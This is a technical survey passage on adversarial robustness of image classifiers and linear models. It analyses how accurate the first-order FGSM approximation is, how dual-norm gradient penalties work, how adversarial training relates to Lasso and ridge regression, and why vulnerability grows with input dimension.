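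Others had already used the same conversion. For attacks on networks that choose actions, *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) sets the L2 and L1 budgets to the norms of a d-dimensional vector with ε in every entry, which are ε√d and εd. Lyu and colleagues applied the scaling across image sizes, raising their L2 budget from 1 on MNIST to about 2 on CIFAR-10 because √(3072/784) ≈ 2.

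Duhme and colleagues instead choose, for each model, dataset and norm, the budget that reduces the model's accuracy to a third of its clean value. This lets them compare the shapes of equally damaging attacks, and they found that values of p between 1.3 and 1.5 gave the best balance between sparse and smooth perturbations. However, a more robust model gets a larger budget, so these budgets can't serve as a common standard for testing robustness.

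### What a penalty guarantees against another norm

A designer may penalise the gradient in one norm and then face an attack in another. For any gradient,

‖g‖₂ ≤ ‖g‖₁ ≤ √d ‖g‖₂.

Suppose that training with an L2 penalty has reduced the L2 norm of the gradient to G. To first order, an L2 attack with the rescaled budget ε√d then increases the loss by at most ε√d G. By the second inequality, the same bound holds for an L-infinity attack with budget ε. This is because the L-infinity box fits inside the L2 ball of radius ε√d.

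The converse is much weaker. If an L1 penalty has reduced the gradient's L1 norm to G, an L-infinity attack with budget ε can raise the loss by at most εG. The L2 norm is then also at most G, but an L2 attack with budget ε√d could still raise the loss by ε√d G, which is 55 times as much on CIFAR-10. This happens when the whole gradient is on one pixel, which is also when the L1 penalty is smallest for a given L2 norm.

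These are worst cases, and real gradients may be far from them. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues warn that a penalty matched to one norm is not guaranteed in advance to work for others, although L1 and L2 penalties had almost identical effects in their CIFAR-10 experiments.

*On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (2024) finds conditions under which matching the penalty to the budget's dual norm does help. It compares L1, L2 and L3 penalties on the weights of models trained against L-infinity attacks, in a high-dimensional theoretical setting. The L1 penalty gave the lowest error when training data were scarce. With each penalty's strength tuned optimally, L1 beat L2 when the budget was large and there were few examples per dimension. For a budget that weights directions unequally, penalising the dual norm also gave better robustness, by a margin that grew with ε.

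### The objection that the L1 penalty is not isotropic

Lyu and colleagues called the L1 penalty mathematically unnatural because it isn't isotropic, meaning it treats directions in input space differently. Rotating a gradient leaves its L2 norm unchanged but can multiply its L1 norm by as much as √d. They expected this dependence on direction to hurt performance, particularly after preprocessing that makes the data resemble a Gaussian cloud with no preferred axes. They also disliked the L-infinity penalty that comes from an L1 budget, because it acts only on the gradient's largest entry, and they concentrated on the L2 penalty.

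Their own experiments offer only slight support. On MNIST, a convolutional maxout network trained with L2 perturbations made 39 errors on 10,000 clean test images and one trained with L-infinity perturbations made 41, but errors on clean images do not measure robustness.

The stronger reply is that the threat model fixes the norm. Zhao treats the norm and the radius as part of the definition of robustness, since different permitted sets reflect different ideas of what counts as small. If an adversary may change each pixel by up to ε, the permitted set is a box aligned with the pixel axes, and the L1 norm of the gradient correctly measures what the adversary can gain. If preprocessing rotates the data, the box rotates too, and the matching penalty is still the L1 norm of the gradient with respect to the original pixels. Lyu and colleagues' worry does apply if a designer takes the L1 norm in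 the rotated coordinates, because that penalty corresponds to a box aligned with the rotated axes rather than the box in the threat model.

The preference for certain axes may also be useful. Reducing any nonzero gradient entry by a small amount lowers the L1 norm by that same amount, however small the entry already is. The L2 norm hardly responds to entries that are already small. An L1 penalty should therefore push more entries all the way to zero. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) establishes such an effect on the weights of linear regression trained against L-infinity attacks. Gong and colleagues use the first-order formula to argue that the attacks also make saliency maps sparser. (A saliency map is a picture of the gradient that shows which pixels most affect the prediction.)

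In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) give a more rigorous argument for two-layer ReLU networks. They analyse an objective closely related to adversarial training, and let the amount of data and the network's width grow while the budget and the weight decay shrink at linked rates. The trained networks then approach a classifier that is optimal on clean data and, among such classifiers, minimises the average L1 norm of its input gradient plus a measure of complexity. In their experiments, adversarial training produced a smaller average L1 norm of the gradient and sparser saliency maps than natural training did.

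That comparison doesn't show that the L1 norm is responsible, since penalising the gradient in another norm might have a similar effect. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) compares L1 and L2 penalties directly. On image data, the L1-penalised networks may have resisted adversarial examples better than the L2-penalised ones, but their gradients were not significantly sparser.

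## In what sense is the formula exact for linear models?

A linear model computes a score w·x + b, where w holds one weight per input feature and b is a constant. The first-order formula is exact for such a model if the loss is also an affine function of the input (a linear function plus a constant). If the loss is a monotone function of the score, one step along the gradient's signs finds the true worst perturbation under an L-infinity budget, but the penalty shifts the score inside the loss instead of being added to the loss as a separate term. If that monotone function is also curved, the attack is still exact, but the clean loss plus the penalty only approximates the robust loss.

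In a linear model, a perturbation δ within the budget ε changes the score by w·δ, which can take any value from −ε‖w‖\* to ε‖w‖\*, where ‖w‖\* is the dual norm of w (the L1 norm for an L-infinity budget). The adversary's search over hundreds of pixels therefore reduces to choosing one number from this interval. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) proves that any convex function of the score, under a mild continuity condition, is largest at one of the interval's two ends.

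### Losses with straight pieces

If L(x) = a·x + c, the gradient equals a everywhere and the linear approximation has no error, so the robust loss is exactly L(x) + ε‖a‖\*. The usual losses are not affine everywhere, but some have affine pieces.

In regression, let r = y − w·x − b be the residual, the true output y minus the prediction. If the loss is the absolute error |r|, the adversary pushes the prediction further from y, and the robust loss is |r| + ε‖w‖\*. The input gradient is w or −w, so the first-order formula gives the same value for any budget ε. The exception is r = 0, where the loss has a kink and the gradient doesn't exist.

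For classification with labels y of +1 and −1, let m = y(w·x + b) be the margin, which is positive when the prediction is correct. Support vector machines use the hinge loss max(0, 1 − m), whose robust version is max(0, 1 − m + ε‖w‖\*). The formula is exact when m is below 1. But when m = 1.5 and ε‖w‖\* = 1, the loss and its gradient are both zero, so the formula gives 0, while the robust loss is 0.5.

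### Logistic regression

Logistic regression uses the loss ζ(−m), where ζ(z) = log(1 + exp z). This is the cross-entropy of a model that gives the correct class a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−m)). The loss falls as the margin grows, so the adversary wants the smallest margin within reach. Under an L-infinity budget, the best perturbation is −εy sign(w), which lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁. The exact robust loss is therefore

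L_rob(x) = ζ(ε‖w‖₁ − m).

To compare this with the first-order formula, let σ(−m) = 1/(1 + exp m) be the probability that the model gives to the wrong class. The input gradient is −yσ(−m)w, so the formula gives

L_rob(x) ≈ ζ(−m) + εσ(−m)‖w‖₁.

The table takes an example with m = 2 and ‖w‖₁ = 10. Its clean loss is 0.127.

| Budget ε | Formula | True robust loss | Share of the true increase missed |
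|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1388 | 0.1394 | 4% |
| 0.1 | 0.246 | 0.313 | 36% |
| 0.2 | 0.365 | 0.693 | 58% |
| 0.5 | 0.723 | 3.049 | 80% |

The formula multiplies the budget by the slope of the loss at the clean input, where the wrong class has a probability of 0.119. The attack raises that probability to 0.269 at ε = 0.1 and to 0.5 at ε = 0.2, where the example lies on the decision boundary. As ε increases further, the slope of the true loss approaches its maximum of ‖w‖₁ per unit of budget, while the formula's slope stays at 12% of that maximum.

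The formula is much more accurate on an example that the model already gets wrong, because the logistic loss is nearly linear there. With m = −2 and ε = 0.1, it gives 3.008 against a true value of 3.049, missing 4% of the increase. The second derivative of the logistic loss is never above 1/4, so the bound from the derivation of the formula limits the remainder to ε²‖w‖₁²/8, which is 0.125 for both examples at ε = 0.1. The actual remainders are 0.067 for the earlier example and 0.041 for this one.

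Goodfellow and colleagues present logistic regression as a case where FGSM is exact, and for the perturbation this is correct. The training objective they print, however, averages ζ(y(ε‖w‖₁ − w·x − b)), which is right only for y = +1. For y = −1 it equals ζ(−ε‖w‖₁ − m), as if the adversary were helping the model. In the example with m = 2 and ε = 0.1, that would be 0.049, which is below the clean loss and so impossible for a robust loss. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, trace the error to a missing label. The sign of the input gradient is −y sign(w), not −sign(w), and with that correction the objective for both classes is

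ζ(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)).

### Squared error

With squared error r² as the loss, the adversary again moves the prediction away from the true output by ε‖w‖\*, which gives

L_rob(x) = (|r| + ε‖w‖\*)² = r² + 2ε|r|‖w‖\* + ε²‖w‖\*².

The input gradient is −2rw and its dual norm is 2|r|‖w‖\*, so the first-order formula contains the first two terms of the robust loss and omits ε²‖w‖\*². With |r| = 0.5, ‖w‖\* = 10 and ε = 0.1, the clean loss is 0.25, the formula gives 1.25 and the exact robust loss is 2.25. The omitted term accounts for more of the increase when the model fits well, and for all of it at r = 0.

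### Why the formula comes out too low

In every example so far, the formula is either exact or too low. This holds for any loss that is convex in x, because a convex function never falls below its tangent:

L_rob(x) ≥ L(x + δ\*) ≥ L(x) + g·δ\* = L(x) + ε‖g‖\_dual.

The first inequality holds because the first-order attack δ\* is within the budget, and the second is convexity.

A monotone loss need not be convex. For example, the probability of the wrong class, σ(−m), flattens out as the margin m becomes more negative. At m = −2 the clean loss is 0.881. With ε‖w‖₁ = 1, the formula gives a robust loss of 0.986, but the true robust loss is 0.953. FGSM still finds the worst perturbation, because any decreasing function of the margin is largest where the margin is smallest.

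### Several outputs

A linear classifier with more than two classes computes one score per class, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The cross-entropy is log(1 + Σ exp(gₖ)), where gₖ is the score of a wrong class k minus the score of the correct class. This loss is convex in x, so the formula still never exceeds the true robust loss. But the loss now depends on several gₖ, and a perturbation that increases one may decrease another.

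A model with three classes and one input feature shows what can go wrong. At x = 0 the two gaps are −1 and −3, and moving x by t changes them to −1 + t and −3 − 4t. The budget is ε = 1.

| Quantity | Loss |
|---|---|
| Clean loss | 0.349 |
| First-order formula | 0.468 |
| Loss after the FGSM step, t = 1 | 0.694 |
| True robust loss, at t = −1 | 1.349 |
| Loss if each gap could reach its own maximum | 1.551 |

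At the clean input, the nearer rival class dominates the gradient, so FGSM moves right. The more distant rival has a steeper score, and moving left makes its score the highest. FGSM therefore fails even though the model's scores are linear, and a better method would have to compare both directions.

Robust accuracy is simpler. An adversary can make class k overtake the correct class c if and only if gₖ + ε‖wₖ − w_c‖₁ is positive, where wₖ and w_c are the two classes' weight vectors. Checking this condition for each rival class therefore shows whether any permitted perturbation changes the prediction.

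The same kind of conflict explains the remark by Lyu and colleagues, mentioned earlier, that linear regression with a matrix of weights is hard to solve exactly. Each row of the matrix produces one output, and each output has its own worst-case perturbation. The remark does not contradict the closed form for squared error, which applies when there is a single output.

They add that replacing the robust loss with its first-order approximation makes the training problem non-convex. This can happen even with a single output. Take one training example with x = 1 and y = 1, a single weight w, and no constant term. The exact robust loss, (|1 − w| + ε|w|)², is convex in w. Between w = 0 and w = 1, the first-order approximation is (1 − w)² + 2εw(1 − w), whose second derivative is 2 − 4ε. This is negative when ε > 1/2, so the approximation is not convex. The exact loss is therefore easier to train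 on here than its approximation.

### Adversarial training against weight decay

The term ε‖w‖₁ looks like L1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of the L1 norm of the weights to the training loss. The two objectives for logistic regression are

- adversarial training: the average of ζ(ε‖w‖₁ − m)
- L1 weight decay: the average of ζ(−m), plus λ‖w‖₁

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that it matters whether the norm is inside the loss or added to it. When ‖w‖₁ grows slightly and an example's margin m stays fixed, weight decay adds λ per unit of growth, whatever the margin. The adversarial loss instead rises by ε times the probability that the model gives to the wrong class on the perturbed input. With ε = 0.1 and ‖w‖₁ = 10, this increase is 0.027 per unit at m = 2 but only 0.000012 at m = 10, so it nearly vanishes on examples that the model classifies confidently. The first-order penalty also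 fades as the margin grows, which can mislead training. If the model cannot reach large margins, the adversarial loss remains sensitive to the norm, and Goodfellow and colleagues expect adversarial training to worsen underfitting.

They consider weight decay even more pessimistic for softmax models, because it treats every class's score as if the adversary could perturb it independently, as in the last row of the table above. They expect the overestimate to grow in deep networks, and give as evidence a maxout network trained on MNIST. FGSM training with ε = 0.25 worked well, but L1 weight decay on the first layer with a coefficient of 0.0025 left the network stuck at over 5% error on the training set. Smaller coefficients allowed it to train but did not improve generalisation.

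They reported no such comparison for logistic regression, but they trained a logistic model to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST. Its error rose from 1.6% on clean images to 99% under FGSM with ε = 0.25. Four years later, Galloway and colleagues tried both remedies on the same task.

| Training | Clean error | FGSM error, ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (Goodfellow and colleagues) | 1.6% | 99% |
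| L2 weight decay, λ = 0.05, starting from the difference of the average 3 and the average 7 | 4% | 59% |
| L2 weight decay, λ = 3.25 | about 4% | 64% |
| L1 weight decay, λ = 3.25 | about 4% | 43% |
| FGSM training, ε = 0.25 | about 4% | about 29% |

Weight decay helps far more than the maxout experiment suggested, and it worked in this linear model with a coefficient 1,300 times as large. L1 decay also gave better resistance to the L-infinity attack than L2 decay with the same coefficient and about the same clean error, as one would expect from the dual norm. Of these models, the one trained with FGSM did best against the attack used in its training.

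Galloway and colleagues nevertheless prefer L2 weight decay because of how models behave under other attacks. They reduced FGSM-trained models to guessing by setting a few pixels to 1, at the positions of the largest and smallest weights. Models with L2 decay withstood both this attack and FGSM reasonably well. An L1 penalty does little to discourage weights that concentrate on a few pixels, the kind of weights this attack exploits. The result is a good argument against relying on a single threat model, but it doesn't show that weight decay is the better defence within the L-infinity budget.

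They also dispute that the adversarial penalty fades on its own. In their runs with ε = 0.25, most examples stayed in the region where ζ is nearly linear. There, ζ(ε‖w‖₁ − m) is approximately ζ(−m) + ε‖w‖₁, which is weight decay with λ = ε. The two accounts apply to different data. The penalty can fade on every example only if some weight vector satisfies m > ε‖w‖₁ for every example, meaning that a linear classifier can separate the classes even after the attack. The 29% error after FGSM training suggests that no linear classifier can do this for 3s and 7s at ε = 0.25.

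When the data are separable in this sense, the penalty's contribution to the loss tends to zero during training, but the penalty still determines which classifier training finds. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) studies gradient descent for logistic regression on such data. The weights grow without limit, and the adversarial loss tends to zero. Ordinary training turns the weights towards the direction with the largest margin on the clean data, measured per unit of L2 norm, while adversarial training turns them towards the direction with the largest margin after the attack. Earlier work had proved this for step sizes exponentially small in the number of features, and Feng and Paudice extend it to any constant step size.

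One of their examples has two inputs, (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), both labelled +1, with no constant term and ε = 1/4. Ordinary training approaches the direction (2, 1). Adversarial training approaches (1, 0), because an adversary can reduce the second feature of the first input to zero. Multiplying the weights by a constant multiplies m and ε‖w‖₁ equally, so the best direction stays the same however small the loss becomes. Convergence is slow, with the distance to the limiting direction shrinking like (log log t)/(log t) after t steps, and no faster in this example.

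### Linear regression, Lasso and ridge

For regression, write an overbar for the average over n training examples. The average robust loss is

mean(r²) + 2ε · mean(|r|) · ‖w‖\* + ε²‖w‖\*².

The middle term is the first-order penalty and the last is the remainder. Two standard methods look similar to this expansion. Lasso adds λ‖w‖₁ to the mean squared error and sets many weights to exactly zero, while ridge regression adds λ‖w‖₂² and shrinks the weights, usually without making them zero.

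Ribeiro and colleagues give conditions under which minimizing the robust loss gives the same solution as Lasso or ridge regression. Suppose all outputs are positive, every feature averages zero, and the weights are small enough that no prediction exceeds its true output. Every residual is then nonnegative, so the average of |r| is the average output ȳ, and the first-order penalty becomes 2εȳ‖w‖\*. For an L-infinity budget, this is exactly a Lasso penalty with λ = 2εȳ. The remainder is a function of the same norm, so when it is included, Lasso still finds the same solution but with a different λ. For an L2 budget, the same argument leads to ridge regression. If the features are symmetrically distributed around zero, a similar equivalence holds approximately without the other conditions.

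They compared the methods on records of 442 diabetes patients with ten measurements each. As the penalty grew, the weights from L-infinity adversarial training and from Lasso followed almost indistinguishable paths. The L2 version resembled ridge regression until the budget was large, when all its weights became exactly zero. Adversarial training gives w = 0 if and only if

ε ≥ ‖Xᵀy‖ / ‖y‖₁,

where X is the matrix of inputs, y is the list of outputs and the norm in the numerator is the attack norm.

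#### Choosing the budget without knowing the noise

Adversarial training has a practical advantage over Lasso because its perturbation budget ε can be set without knowing the size of the noise. If the outputs are a linear function of the inputs plus random noise e, the standard error bound for Lasso requires λ > 3‖Xᵀe‖\_∞/n, so noisier data need a larger λ. Ribeiro and colleagues prove a comparable bound for L-infinity training when ε > 3‖Xᵀe‖\_∞/‖e‖₁. Doubling the noise doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the required ε does not change. For Gaussian noise, a suitable ε is proportional to M√((log d)/n), where M is the largest feature value and d is the number of features.

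The first-order penalty shows why. Its effective Lasso coefficient is 2ε times the average absolute residual, which grows with the noise automatically.

Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024) test this in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* by predicting a trait of 504 wheat lines from their genomes. Adversarial training with a default budget explained 35% of the variance in the trait. Lasso explained 38%, but only after cross-validation, which repeatedly searches for the best λ on held-out data. The interquartile ranges overlapped almost completely. They also use the exact formula to speed up training. Their regression solver finished in under five minutes on this dataset, while a general-purpose convex solver had not converged after a day.

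#### Fitting the training data exactly

With more features than examples, many weight vectors usually fit the data perfectly. Every residual is then zero, so every input gradient is zero, and the first-order formula gives all of these models a robust loss of 0 at any budget. The true robust loss of each model is ε²‖w‖\*², so which model is best depends only on the remainder.

Ribeiro and colleagues prove that, below a threshold budget, adversarial training selects the perfect fit with the smallest dual norm. Above the threshold, that fit is no longer optimal. The threshold is

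1 / ( n‖α‖\_∞ ), where α maximises α·y subject to ‖Xᵀα‖ ≤ 1.

The proof assumes that the rows of X are linearly independent. Adversarial training reaches a minimum-norm fit at a specific positive budget, whereas lasso and ridge regression only approach one as λ goes to 0. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* reported this abrupt change in 2022 but did not give the exact threshold.

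The example with x = 1 and y = 1 shows the jump. For w between 0 and 1, the robust loss is (1 − w + εw)², the square of a straight line. The line slopes down if ε < 1, so the minimum is at the perfect fit w = 1, and it slopes up if ε > 1, so the minimum is at w = 0. Ridge regression instead gives w = 1/(1 + λ), which falls smoothly from 1 towards 0 as λ grows. The first-order formula is zero at w = 1 for every ε, so minimising it would keep the perfect fit even when ε > 1 and the best robust model ignores the input.

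A minimum-norm fit can be vulnerable to attack on new data. Ribeiro and colleagues bound the difference between its root-mean-square errors with and without an attack. Because the residuals on the training data are zero, their bound simplifies to the test budget times ‖w‖\*, which can be large. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) proves that, when the noise is not small, a minimum-L2-norm fit can predict clean data almost optimally and still have an exploding adversarial error. This happens because fitting the noise requires large weights. Without noise, the same estimator is robust.

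#### Later results

Square-root Lasso, which adds λ‖w‖₁ to the root-mean-square residual, also lets the user choose its coefficient without knowing the noise level. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, explain the resemblance with the shared-budget adversary introduced earlier. If the budget caps the root mean square of the perturbation sizes, the exact worst-case loss is

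( √mean(r²) + ε‖w‖\* )².

For L-infinity perturbations, minimising this is the same as square-root Lasso. If each example has its own cap, the result is adversarial training. Stefansson and colleagues prove that the whole family between these cases shares the threshold behaviour and the independence from the noise level. With the budget set as above, the prediction error falls at least as fast as 1/√n, and as fast as 1/n if few true weights are nonzero and the features are not too strongly correlated. *High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression* (2024) had already proved such a fast rate for adversarial training.

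Under an L2 budget, gradient descent on half the exact loss, ½(|r| + ε‖w‖₂)², shrinks the weights towards zero with a strength of ε|r|/‖w‖₂ + ε² per unit of weight, while also fitting them to the data. Adversarial training is therefore like ridge regression with a coefficient that falls as the fit improves. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) makes a version of this precise for stochastic gradient descent on Gaussian data. Up to constant factors, the loss evolves like that of ordinary least squares with an adaptive learning rate and an adaptive ridge coefficient, and when training converges, the final weights solve a ridge problem.

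### One linear region of a ReLU network

The inputs that activate the same units of a ReLU network form a linear region, and within it the logits (the scores that enter the softmax) are affine in x. Take a network with two classes, and let s(x) be the logit of the correct class minus the other. If the whole L-infinity box around x lies in one region, the logistic result applies without change:

L_rob(x) = ζ( ε‖∇s(x)‖₁ − s(x) ).

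With s(x) = 2 and ‖∇s(x)‖₁ = 10, the first-order formula misses 36% of the increase in loss at ε = 0.1, just as it does for logistic regression, even though the logits have no curvature. Linearizing only the logits and then computing the exact loss removes this error. With more than two classes, the softmax problem returns, and one gradient may not be enough to find the best perturbation even inside a single region. Larger boxes cross into other regions, where the affine function has different weights. How closely a real network follows these results therefore depends on how many regions an attack crosses and how much the gradient changes between them.

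## Does linearity explain adversarial examples and the success of FGSM?

The researchers who first reported adversarial examples, in 2013, suspected that deep networks were too nonlinear. On this view, adversarial examples lie in pockets close to almost every image, but the pockets are so small that only a careful search finds them. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed instead that networks behave so linearly that many tiny pixel changes add up to a large change in the output.

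The linearity explanation combines three separate claims: that one gradient step changes many predictions, that input gradients are large, and that near-linear behaviour makes networks vulnerable. Evidence for one claim doesn't settle the others, since a linear model can be hard to attack and a single gradient step can fool a nonlinear one.

### The fast gradient sign method

FGSM adds ε sign(g) to the image, which, as shown earlier, raises the linearised loss as much as an L-infinity budget allows. It needs only one gradient, whereas the attack that preceded it used an iterative optimiser that was too slow to run inside a training loop.

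Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a range of models.

| Model | Data | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression (linear scores) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Twelve maxout networks, averaged | MNIST | 0.25 | 91.1% | – |
| Deep Boltzmann machine (a generative model) | MNIST | 0.25 | 97.5% | – |
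| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The MNIST budget of 0.25 allows a plainly visible change of about 64 brightness levels out of 255. Goodfellow and colleagues defend it by arguing that MNIST pixels are nearly all ink or no ink, and that people can still read the altered digits easily. That is reasonable, but it differs from the camera precision argument, which applies to changes of about one level. The CIFAR-10 budget applies to preprocessed images with a standard deviation of about 0.5.

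Averaging twelve networks gave almost no protection. Even when the attack targeted only one of them, the average misclassified 87.9% of the images, so the weakness is not specific to individual training runs.

Training on an equal mix of clean and FGSM images reduced the maxout network's error under FGSM to the 17.9% reported earlier. Training with random noise of ±ε barely helped, and noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε did no better, with an error of 90.4%. In a large network, FGSM training also reduced the error on clean images, from 1.14% with ordinary training to an average of 0.78% over five runs.

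When the FGSM-trained network was wrong on an adversarial image, its average confidence was still 81.4%. The 17.9% error rate was measured with the same single-step attack used in training. A network can resist one step and remain vulnerable to several, so this figure alone doesn't establish robustness to the worst permitted perturbation.

### The argument from many small changes

The linear explanation starts from a score w·x with n inputs, whose weights have an average absolute value of a. Moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by

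εan.

With n = 784 pixels, an average absolute weight of a = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, each pixel contributes 0.005 on average, but the score moves by εan ≈ 3.9. The product an is the L1 norm of w, so this is the dual-norm formula applied to a linear score. If a stays fixed, the change in the score grows in proportion to n, even though the budget per pixel does not depend on n. Goodfellow and colleagues compare this to "accidental steganography" because the model responds to a faint signal that matches its weights, even when the rest of the image is much stronger.

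"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" extends the argument to deep networks by arguing that people design them to be nearly linear. ReLU and maxout units are piecewise linear because such units are easy to train, and practitioners tune sigmoid networks so that their units operate mostly in the nearly straight part of the sigmoid curve. If this is right, the near-linearity that makes networks easy to train also makes them easy to attack.

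The success of FGSM is weaker evidence for linearity than it may seem, because an attack succeeds if the loss rises far enough along the path, whether or not it rises in a straight line. In the earlier logistic regression example with a margin of 2, the attack reaches the decision boundary at ε = 0.2, although the first-order formula misses 58% of the increase in the loss.

For more direct evidence, Goodfellow and colleagues moved one image of a 4 along the FGSM direction and plotted all ten of a maxout network's class scores against ε. The curves consisted of visibly straight segments, and the wrong predictions persisted over a wide range of ε. This counts against the idea that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets, though the plot covers only a single image.

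"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also argues that linearity explains why adversarial examples transfer between models. If different networks resemble the same linear classifier, they should make the same mistakes. Its experiment tested two shallow models, softmax regression and an RBF network, on FGSM images generated using a maxout network. When softmax regression and the maxout network both misclassified an image, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. For the RBF network and the maxout network, the figure was 54.3%. Random guessing among the nine wrong classes would match about 11% of the time.

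The higher agreement with the linear model fits the hypothesis. But Goodfellow and colleagues also attribute the RBF network's agreement to a linear component in its behaviour, so it is hard to know what result would have counted against the hypothesis. Two models could also agree because they learned similar gradients, even if neither is close to linear. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that their hypothesis does not explain all the shared mistakes.

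The RBF network is also their main example of a nonlinear model that resists attack. Its units respond strongly only to inputs near a stored template, so its confidence drops as an image moves away from the template. It was wrong on over half of the FGSM images, but with very low confidence. However, it has less capacity than a maxout network and generalises worse, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of linearity. When they tried deeper models with enough of this nonlinearity to resist attack, every one had a high error on its training set.

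### Vulnerability grows like √d at initialisation

The expression εan grows in proportion to the number of inputs only if the average weight stays the same. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues observe that in neural networks it does not. Standard initialisation gives each weight a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs to its unit, so that the unit's output keeps the same typical size. For one linear unit connected to d pixels, the weights then have a typical size of 1/√d, and an L-infinity adversary can change its output by an amount proportional to

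ε × d × 1/√d = ε√d.

If the unit's weights are normally distributed with variance 1/d, their L1 norm is about 0.8√d, which is 44 for a CIFAR-10 image. If the pixel values have a root mean square of 0.5, the unit's output is typically about 0.5 in absolute value. Changing every pixel value by about three brightness levels out of 255 is enough to cancel this output, and for a 256 by 256 colour image, about a third of a level is enough.

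Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that the same growth holds for deep ReLU networks of almost any shape, under these assumptions:

- Every unit after the input has a ReLU that is active half the time, independently of the weights.
- The units form layers, and a path from input to output passes through each layer at most once.
- Every weight has mean zero and variance 2/k, where k is the number of inputs to its unit.
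- Weights in different layers are independent, and weights into the same unit are uncorrelated.
- Every pixel has the same collection of paths to the output, in terms of the number of inputs to the units along them.

Standard initialisation satisfies the conditions on the weights. The ReLU condition is usually a good approximation. The symmetry condition holds exactly for fully connected networks and nearly holds for convolutional ones, apart from effects at the image borders. By the theorem, the L1 norm of the loss gradient then grows like √d. With the rescaled budgets introduced earlier, the first-order increase in the loss also grows like √d for every Lp attack.

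The proof counts paths. The derivative of a class score with respect to one pixel is a sum over all active paths from that pixel to the score, and each path contributes the product of its weights. Squaring the sum and averaging over the random weights eliminates the cross terms, because the products for different paths are uncorrelated. A path through units with k₁, k₂, … inputs contributes

(2/k₁ × 1/2) × (2/k₂ × 1/2) × … = 1/(k₁k₂…),

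where each 2/k is the variance of a weight and each 1/2 is the chance that the ReLU is active. This product is also the probability that a random walk from the score back to the pixels follows the path, if it chooses uniformly among a unit's inputs at every step. Every walk ends at some pixel, so the contributions of all the pixels add up to 1. By symmetry each pixel receives 1/d, which gives a typical gradient entry of 1/√d and an L1 norm proportional to √d. The depth and widths of the network cancel out.

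The loss gradient combines the gradients of the class scores, with coefficients that depend on the predicted probabilities. These coefficients affect the size of the gradient but not its growth with d. The theorem doesn't cover residual networks because their skip connections violate its assumption about the weights, but Simon-Gabriel and colleagues expect the same principles to apply.

### One step through a random convolutional network

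A large gradient at the clean image does not guarantee that a finite step succeeds, because the gradient could change along the way. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, rule this out for random convolutional networks with two classes, in which the sign of a single output determines the prediction. For a fixed input with entries between −1 and 1, they show that three things hold with high probability:

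1. The output is at most a in absolute value.
2. The gradient of the output has an L2 norm of at least C.
3. Within an L2 distance of 2a/C from the input, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

The constants a and C don't depend on the image size. An adversary who follows the gradient can therefore change the output at a rate of at least 2C/3 over a distance of 2a/C. The total change is at least 4a/3, which is more than enough to reverse the sign. A more technical version of the argument shows that a single gradient step of constant length also reverses the sign with probability at least 95%.

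The bound on the change in the gradient is a form of approximate linearity. As the number of positions in the image increases, the individual entries of the gradient shrink, and the bound shrinks with them. The slope therefore stays nearly constant over the distance the attack needs, even though the network is not linear.

If most pixel values are not close to zero, the image's L2 norm grows like √d while the step's length stays constant, so the perturbation is about 1/√d of the image's norm. This is essentially the smallest possible, because a random linear classifier typically requires a perturbation of the same order. Earlier proofs showed that perturbations of this size exist for fully connected networks, but the previous result for convolutional networks required a larger perturbation and gave no method for finding it.

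Daniely and Mehalel assume smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU, and a fixed number of layers whose widths don't increase too much from one to the next. They conjecture that similar ideas would work for ReLU. The larger limitation is that their result covers only networks with random weights. Training could raise the margins faster than the gradients, and attacks would then need larger perturbations.

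### What happens after training

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested whether the √d growth persists after training. They enlarged the CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained one convolutional network for each combination of image size and PGD training strength. All the networks had the same number of parameters and a very similar structure. The table compares the growth that the two scaling rules predict.

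| Pixels per side | Input values d | Growth proportional to d | Growth proportional to √d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3,072 | 1 | 1 |
| 64 | 12,288 | 4 | 2 |
| 128 | 49,152 | 16 | 4 |
| 256 | 196,608 | 64 | 8 |

As image size increased, the average L1 norm of the gradient on test images grew in proportion to √d and the attack changed more predictions, while clean accuracy stayed the same. The attack budget was only 0.08% of the pixel range, a fifth of one brightness level, so this tests the first-order formula where it should work best. Stronger PGD training weakened and eventually removed the dependence on image size, but clean accuracy started to fall about when the dependence had nearly vanished.

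Copying pixels does not make the images harder to classify robustly. A classifier for the large images could average the copies of each pixel and then apply a classifier for the small ones. Its predictions would be the same, and so would the L1 norm of its gradient, because each of the c copies would have 1/c of the original gradient entry. The observed growth must therefore come from the networks and their training.

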